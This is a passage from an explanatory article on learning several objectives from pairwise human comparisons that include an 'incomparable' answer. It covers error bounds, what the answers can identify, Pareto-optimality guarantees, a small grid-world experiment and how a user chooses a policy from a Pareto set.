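5. That makes the probability of "equal" constant as well. It is zero at the ends, so it would be zero in the middle, where it is supposed to be the most likely answer.

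### The error bound

If the fitting procedure finds the lowest point of the loss, the error in the predicted answers is, with high probability and apart from constants and logarithms, at most

m^1.5 × k / √N.

Here m is the number of objectives, k the number of features and N the number of comparisons. Each utility is a weighted sum of the features, and the error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones. Doubling the number of features requires four times as many comparisons for the same guarantee, and going from two objectives to three requires 3.4 times as many.

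For small errors, this divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the error in the probabilities, so halving the guaranteed error takes 16 times as many comparisons. Halving the error in Zhu and colleagues' bound for a single linear utility takes only four times as many. A better proof might narrow this gap.

A procedure that stops in the wrong valley has an additional error of up to a constant times

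√(m × k) × share of "incomparable" answers.

Collecting more comparisons does not reduce this term. If the share of "incomparable" answers rises from 10% to 30%, the term triples, so the guarantee is weakest for the tasks with the most conflict, which are the tasks the model is meant for.

With two objectives, an exact procedure avoids the extra term. For the "incomparable" answers, it tries each possible combination of which trajectory is ahead on which objective. Once a combination is fixed, the loss is convex. The number of fits grows quickly with the number of features. For 100 "incomparable" answers, the paper's formula gives up to 100 fits with two features, 3.9 million with five, and about 4.5 × 10^16 with fifteen. Nobody has found an efficient exact procedure for three objectives.

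### What the answers can identify

Even unlimited answers leave some things open, because the four probabilities depend only on the sum of the differences and their spread.

With one objective there is no spread, and the answers determine the utility differences. With two objectives, the answers determine the two differences but not which objective each belongs to. If the sum is 4 and the gap is 2, for example, the differences are 3 and 1, but either could belong to speed. The designer can usually tell the two learned objectives apart by looking at them.

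With three objectives, the problem is much worse, because infinitely many sets of learned objectives fit the answers equally well, each a rotated mixture of the true ones. For example, the differences (2, −1, −1), (1, 1, −2) and (1.73, −1.73, 0) all have a sum of 0 and the same spread, so the model predicts the same answers for all three, even though one trajectory is ahead on one objective in the first case, ahead on two in the second, and tied on one in the third.

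The algorithm also cannot infer both the size of a conflict and the annotator's sensitivity to it, γ, from the answers. A difference of (3, −3) with γ = 1 gives the same probabilities as (6, −6) with γ = 0.5. The algorithm therefore has to fix γ in advance. If that value is twice the true one, the learned objectives are half as far apart as the true ones.

### Which policies are Pareto optimal

The learned utilities go to a multi-objective reinforcement learning algorithm, which finds the best policy for each set of weights on the objectives. Drago and colleagues proved how much of the result carries over to the true objectives, assuming that the learned model predicts the annotator's answers perfectly:

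| Objectives | Weights on the learned objectives | Guarantee for the true objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Any number | Equal | The policy is also best for equal weights on the true objectives |
| Two | Any that give both objectives some weight | Pareto optimal |
| Three | Close to equal, such as 60%, 30% and 10% | Pareto optimal |
| Three | Further from equal, such as 70%, 20% and 10% | Only approximately Pareto optimal |

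With more than three objectives, nearly equal weights still lead to Pareto-optimal policies, but the range of such weights shrinks. The theorem gives no bound for weights outside that range.

With three objectives, "approximately" allows another policy to be better on every one of them by as much as a quarter of the largest range of any objective. In an example from the proof, with round numbers, the robot can stay put, which scores 0 on all three objectives, or deliver, which is better on all three and scores 0.24, 0.24 and 1. One rotation that fits all the answers turns the scores for delivering into 0.75, 0.75 and −0.01. A user who puts all the weight on the third learned objective then gets a robot that stays put.

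The algorithm is also not guaranteed to find the whole Pareto set. If γ is twice its true value, a weight of 100% on one of two learned objectives corresponds to a weight of only 75% on the true one. The algorithm can then find policies only for true weights between 25% and 75%, so the user will not see the most one-sided options.

Equal weights are also less neutral than they sound. The model scales each objective by how much it shifts the odds between "better" and "worse". If an annotator notices small differences in speed but often misses small differences in distance, speed gets the larger scale. The policy for equal weights then trades speed against distance at a rate that reflects how well she notices differences in each as much as her priorities.

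### What the model requires

The designer has to know the number of objectives. Drago and colleagues consider this reasonable, because an engineer usually knows that speed and safety matter and can tell the annotator. Working the number out from the answers would be difficult, because even for a noiseless finite partial order, finding the smallest number of utilities that reproduces it is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm is fast on all large cases.

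The analysis also assumes a known list of features, so the problem of missing features remains. If the list leaves out distance from people, the features on it can't explain the conflict between speed and safety.

Identifying the utilities also takes more varied comparisons than before. A single linear reward has one weight per feature, so k suitably different feature differences are enough. The spread depends on the square of a weighted combination of features, which has a separate coefficient for every feature and every pair of features. That makes at least k(k + 1)/2 distinct differences:

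| Features | Single linear reward | Four-answer model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 15 | 15 | 120 |
| 25 | 25 | 325 |

These are the minimum numbers of different questions. The annotator has to give many more answers than that, because the answers are noisy. Some comparisons must also have differences that point in the same direction but vary in size, so that the algorithm can distinguish an annotator who answers "incomparable" out of general habit from one who does so in response to conflict.

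### The grid-world illustration

The only experiment so far is small. An agent moved around a grid of 25 cells for 20 steps at a time, and a separate feature counted its visits to each cell. The objectives were to reach the bottom-right corner, to be near the top row and, in only half of the experiment, to keep away from cells next to obstacles. A program gave 5,000 answers in each of ten runs.

With two objectives, the fit recovered the reward for the corner almost exactly and the reward for the top row up to a constant. With three, it partly mixed the objectives' rewards, as the theory predicts. Part of the penalty for obstacles appeared in the other two rewards, and the reward for the top row also favoured the corner.

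The program drew its answers from the four-answer model, and the fitting procedure was given the true value of γ. The experiment therefore illustrates what the model can identify when all its assumptions hold. Drago and colleagues left other environments, other kinds of features and annotators who do not fit the model to future work. People needed 11.7 seconds per pair for videos of a robot arm. At that rate, 5,000 answers would take about 16 hours, which is a lot for a grid of 25 cells.

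Nobody has yet tested the model with people. Psychological experiments give some reason to expect that a fourth answer would help. Drago and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Tversky and Shafir, in which people put off decisions more often when the options conflicted, and a 2022 study by Costa-Gomes and colleagues, in which people who could defer a choice were more consistent than people who had to choose. But an annotator may also press "incomparable" because she is tired or did not understand the clip. The model has a single number, β, for all such reasons, so they will register as conflict if they occur more often with some pairs than with others. Asking again with one option clearly improved would be a useful check here too.

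### Choosing from a Pareto set

When the model works, it produces a set of policies, but the robot can follow only one at a time. Adikari and colleagues let each user choose the policy that suits them best.

The set can be large. Varying the weights in steps of 10% gives 11 combinations for two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five, although many of them may lead to the same policy. The set can also lack a sensible compromise. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on speed and safety. None of them dominates another, but a weighted sum never selects the third, because it always scores 4 and one of the others always scores at least 5. Tossing a coin to choose between the first two gives an average of (5, 5), which is higher than (4, 4) on both objectives, but half of the crossings in a corridor would then be reckless.

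Further comparisons can help a user choose. In *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018), the user compares outcomes whose scores on each objective are already known. In *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (2023), she compares policies or sets of trajectories. Both papers aim to estimate the weight she gives each objective. This again assumes that she has a rate of exchange between objectives, but at a later stage, when she can see what the robot can do. She can then choose between deliveries that take 20 seconds and stay 50 cm away from people and deliveries that take 15 seconds and pass within 10 cm, without having to say how many seconds a centimetre is worth in general.

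She may still be unable to say which option she prefers. Drago and colleagues cite Sen's argument that it is then rational to take any option that no other option beats. Her choice determines what the robot does but does not reveal a preference, so an algorithm that recorded it as a comparison would repeat the mistake of forcing her to rank the options. The outcome also depends on who chooses, since the nurse waiting for the parcel and the patient with a walking frame could accept the same Pareto set and choose opposite ends of it.
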